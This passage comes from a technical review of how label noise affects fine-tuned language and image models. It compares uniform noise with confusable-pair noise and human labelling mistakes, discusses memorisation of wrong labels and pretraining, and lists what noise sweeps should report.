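| Uniform, 10% | 9.3% | 0.2 | 9.3 | 3.1 |
| Uniform, 20% | 19.4% | 3.4 | 19.4 | 6.9 |
| Uniform, 40% | 39.1% | 8.7 | 39.1 | 19.5 |
| Confusable pairs, 20% | 19.4% | 7.4 | 19.4 | 10.1 |

Laya's error is already 13.1% without added noise, so a sampler starting there would have a slope of about 0.8 rather than one, and would lose roughly 7, 16 and 31 points at the three uniform noise levels. Laya's losses are far smaller. The difference between the two kinds of noise at 20% is also evidence against the sampler account, since a sampler would lose about as much under either.

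Confusable-pair noise did more than twice as much harm as uniform noise at the same rate. It was also more harmful to the simple classifier, which lost 35.1 points at 40% confusable-pair noise. Khan and Misri did not try that setting on Laya. The comparison does not show whether the extra harm comes from the wrong labels agreeing with one another or from their similarity to the correct answers. Separating the two would require a run in which each answer had a fixed partner chosen at random. Khan and Misri also picked the partners using the test items, which could exaggerate the harm on those items.

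To compare the two curves with real mistakes, a second language model from a different family labelled the test items independently. Its label differed from the original on 33 items with a choice of answers, and on 16 of those it chose the confusable partner. Choosing among the wrong answers at random would have given about nine. With so few items, this is only modest evidence that natural disagreements resemble confusable-pair noise. The choice of curve matters even at low error rates. If 3.5% of labels were wrong, interpolating between the measured rates gives a loss of 0.1 points for uniform noise and 1.3 for confusable-pair noise.

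Khan and Misri trained only one model per noisy condition and drew every test item from the same generator as the training data, so they did not test the models under distribution shift. They also trained for only four epochs and did not measure how many of the wrong labels each model reproduced, so the resulting curve may not describe an interpolating classifier.

When the model was trained on half of the examples, 20% uniform noise raised the error by 5.6 points, compared with 3.4 points on the full training set. If that difference holds up in repeated runs, the noise curve still depended on the size of the training set.

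### Why the curve might start so flat

Short training is one possible explanation, because networks usually memorise wrong labels late. After five epochs, the MNIST networks of Baygorrea and Gomes still gave the correct digit for 96% of the mislabelled training images at p = 0.2, and for 83% at p = 0.8. *Reason to Rote* (2025) reports that language models trained on addition examples with some wrong answers, such as 3012 + 2473 = 7143, first answered even these sums correctly and memorised the wrong answers later. They still answered new sums almost perfectly after memorising, so fitting wrong labels did little harm on that task.

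Li, Fan and colleagues (2026), in *Find, Count and Fix Wrong Labels from a Trained Model*, wanted to detect wrong labels after a model has memorised them, so they measured how many the model reproduced, which Khan and Misri did not do. In one experiment, they fine-tuned a pretrained image network, ViT-S, on photographs of 1,000 species with 40% of the labels wrong. The wrong labels named either a random species or a fixed related one.

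| Wrong labels reproduced after | Random species | Related species |
|---|---|---|
| 2 epochs | 0.2% | 22.6% |
| 5 epochs | 5.2% | 59.6% |
| 10 epochs | 98.6% | 95.1% |
| 40 epochs | 100% | 100% |

Some of the early agreement with related-species labels is probably ordinary confusion between similar species. Even so, the table suggests why uniform noise could look nearly harmless after four epochs, when confusable-pair noise already does damage. Final test accuracy was 59.0% with random wrong labels and 49.7% with related ones, so the difference persisted after the network had fitted every label. A sampler would reach 59.0% at this noise level only if its accuracy without noise were about 98%. That is implausible with 1,000 species and 50 training images each, so the network must have averaged over several labels to some extent.

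Pretraining may also flatten the curve, even when the model fits the noise. Li and colleagues fine-tuned ViT-S on CIFAR-10 for 40 epochs, using either uniformly flipped labels or labels with human annotators' mistakes. The table gives percentages averaged over five seeds. The percentage of training labels that the model did not reproduce comes from a sample of 5,000 training images.

| Training labels | Wrong labels | Training labels not reproduced | Clean test error |
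|---|---|---|---|
| Original | 0 | 0.0 | 1.6 |
| Human, majority of three annotators | 9.0 | 0.0 | 5.4 |
| Human, one annotator | 17.2 | 0.1 | 9.0 |
| Uniform flips | 20.0 | 0.2 | 9.4 |
| Human, worst of three annotators | 40.2 | 0.6 | 27.9 |
| Uniform flips | 60.0 | 1.9 | 51.9 |

With 20% uniform noise, the network reproduced about 99% of the wrong labels, yet its error was 9.4%. Feature calibration predicts a much higher error, within 1.6 points of 20%. The error curve's average slope is about 0.4 up to p = 0.2 and 1.1 between p = 0.2 and p = 0.6. Because the network fit nearly all the wrong labels at p = 0.2, incomplete fitting is not needed to explain the shallow start.

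These runs do not prove that pretraining is responsible, because no matching network was trained from scratch. Li and colleagues also trained on randomly shifted and mirrored images, and used a higher learning rate for the original labels than for the noisy ones. Both the intercept and the slope are therefore harder to interpret than in a sweep designed for this purpose.

Their text models were much less robust. Li and colleagues fine-tuned two pretrained encoders, RoBERTa and DeBERTa, for 20 epochs on tasks with two or three classes and 40% uniform noise. Average test errors were between 32% and 40%, close to what a sampler would give. On one task, three of the five RoBERTa runs did not fit the wrong labels. The standard deviation of accuracy between seeds was 8.3 points on that task, compared with 0.5 or less for RoBERTa on the others. This spread would be expected if the runs that did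 not fit the wrong labels stayed more accurate, but the paper gives only the average test accuracy.

Short training is thus the best-supported explanation for Laya's small losses, though pretraining and the number of classes may also contribute. With two classes, a 40% flip rate leaves the correct label with a 60 to 40 majority. Many of Laya's test items had twelve possible answers, so at that rate each wrong answer had a share of under 4%, and even a weak tendency to average would favour the correct one.

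Earlier work on BERT, a pretrained encoder, found a similar contrast between kinds of noise. In *Is BERT Robust to Label Noise?*, Zhu, Hedderich and colleagues (2022) found that methods for handling noisy labels did not always improve BERT and sometimes made it worse. According to *Handling Realistic Label Noise in BERT Text Classification* (2023), they concluded that BERT is robust to noise that does not depend on the input, where early stopping is enough to prevent overfitting. None of the methods Zhu and colleagues tried improved BERT's best accuracy under input-dependent noise.

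### Wrong labels, typing errors and bad grammar

In *Analyzing the Effect of Noise in LLM Fine-tuning*, Li and Sen (2026) compared wrong labels with errors in the input text. They fine-tuned GPT-2 (124 million parameters), Qwen2 (500 million) and Llama-2 (7 billion) to judge whether a review is positive or negative, answer questions about a passage, and translate English into French. To add label noise, they reversed the sentiment in the first task, substituted another question's answer in the second, and substituted an unrelated translation in the third. In the other two conditions, they left the target output unchanged and put typing errors into about 10% of the input's words, or grammatical errors into about 15%.

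Each kind of noise affected 20%, 30% or 40% of the training examples. The table gives accuracy for sentiment, F1 (a measure of word overlap with the correct answer) for question answering and BLEU (overlap with a reference translation) for translation. Higher scores are better for all three.

| Task and model | Clean | Wrong labels, 20% | 30% | 40% | Typing errors, 40% | Grammar errors, 40% |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
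| Sentiment, GPT-2 | 91.3 | 90.7 | 88.8 | 75.5 | 90.9 | 91.4 |
| Sentiment, Qwen2 | 94.4 | 90.7 | 81.6 | 57.7 | 94.2 | 94.3 |
| Sentiment, Llama-2 | 94.1 | 91.6 | 95.1 | 85.1 | 94.1 | 93.8 |
| Questions, GPT-2 | 35.5 | 33.7 | 32.6 | 31.6 | 44.0 | 35.7 |
| Questions, Qwen2 | 68.0 | 60.9 | 51.9 | 49.7 | 69.6 | 70.6 |
| Questions, Llama-2 | 85.7 | 79.0 | 52.2 | 73.9 | 83.7 | 86.5 |
| Translation, GPT-2 | 5.1 | 3.8 | 2.5 | 1.8 | 4.8 | 5.0 |
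| Translation, Qwen2 | 44.8 | 43.5 | 42.4 | 42.7 | 44.5 | 44.2 |
| Translation, Llama-2 | 52.0 | 51.9 | 50.0 | 50.4 | 52.0 | 52.7 |

At 40%, wrong labels did more harm in every row than input errors, which usually had little effect. A typing error normally leaves a review's meaning intact, so the model still learns from a correctly labeled example.

Only the sentiment rows are comparable to a flip probability sweep. At 20% noise, all three accuracy losses are well below the 20 points that a slope of one would give. Qwen2's accuracy then falls much more steeply, and at 40% noise it is slightly below the 60% that a model would reach if it sampled from the noisy label distribution and made no other errors.

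The exact shape of these curves is unreliable. Llama-2 scored higher on sentiment with 30% of the labels wrong than with none wrong, and it scored much lower on questions at 30% than at 40%. When Li and Sen repeated the 40% sentiment run with three other seeds, accuracy was 95.7%, 83.5% and 27.2%, so a single run could have made the model look either highly robust or not robust at all. The lowest result is far below the 50% expected from guessing, but the model may not have learned the reversed labels, because these models write out their answers and any answer other than "positive" or "negative" counts as wrong. Under this scoring, Llama-2 got only 1.1% before fine-tuning.

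The label flips in Li and Sen's main results may not have been random. In a separate comparison on GPT-2, flipping 40% of the labels at random gave an accuracy of 82.3%, while flipping the examples with the most influence on the model gave 75.5%. The figure in the main results is 75.5%. Li and Sen trained for three epochs on sentiment data and do not report accuracy on the flipped examples, so their sweep, like Khan and Misri's, cannot show what happens at interpolation.

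### Uniform noise can be harsher than human mistakes

Paleka and Sanyal measured worst-case error, which is the error when an attacker slightly alters each image. On CIFAR-10, and on CIFAR-100 with about 40% wrong labels, uniform label flips raised this error more than human labeling mistakes did.

Another construction reflects people's tendency to mislabel unusual images. Half of the inputs fall into a few common groups, and the other half into many rare ones. Uniform flips leave every interpolating classifier with a large worst-case error. If the same number of flips falls only on the rare groups, some interpolating classifier has a very small worst-case error, because few inputs lie near any wrong label. The result does not show that training finds such a classifier.

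For ordinary clean error, the results of Li and colleagues point slightly the other way. On CIFAR-10, a second pretrained network, ConvNeXt-T, had an error of 8.0% with 17.2% human mistakes and 7.6% with 20% uniform flips, so the human labels did a little more harm even though fewer of them were wrong. ViT-S had nearly equal errors in the same two conditions. At around 40% noise the comparison is unclear, because Li and colleagues did not run uniform noise at that level on CIFAR-10.

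The two findings are compatible. Mislabeling an unusual image affects predictions for few other images, but annotators also confuse similar classes, and those mistakes can accumulate near the boundary between the classes. Uniform noise may therefore overstate or understate the harm of real mistakes, depending on which error is measured.

### What a sweep on a pretrained model has to report

Before comparing such a curve with those of interpolating classifiers, a reader needs to know:

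- **How much of the noise the model fitted.** At each p, this is the share of flipped training examples for which the final model gives the flipped label.
- **Accuracy before fine-tuning.** Laya answered 69.4% of the test items correctly before seeing any of the training labels. A model that ignored its labels completely would have a perfectly flat curve at 30.6% error.
- **A clean run with the same settings.** The learning rate, number of epochs and augmentation have to match those of the noisy runs, or the intercept belongs to a different training method.
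- **The structure of the noise.** This includes the number of classes, the table T or the rule for choosing wrong labels, and whether the flipped examples were a random sample.
- **Errors for each class.** Structured noise can ruin one class while barely changing the average.
- **Variation between runs.** At 40% noise, Llama-2's results differed by almost 70 points between seeds.

None of the three 2026 papers provides all of this for text. Khan and Misri report a matching clean run and the accuracy before fine-tuning, but not the fitted share. Li and colleagues measured the fit but did not train their text models on clean labels. Khan and Misri did not save their noisy models, so measuring the fitted share would mean retraining them and running each one on its own training examples.
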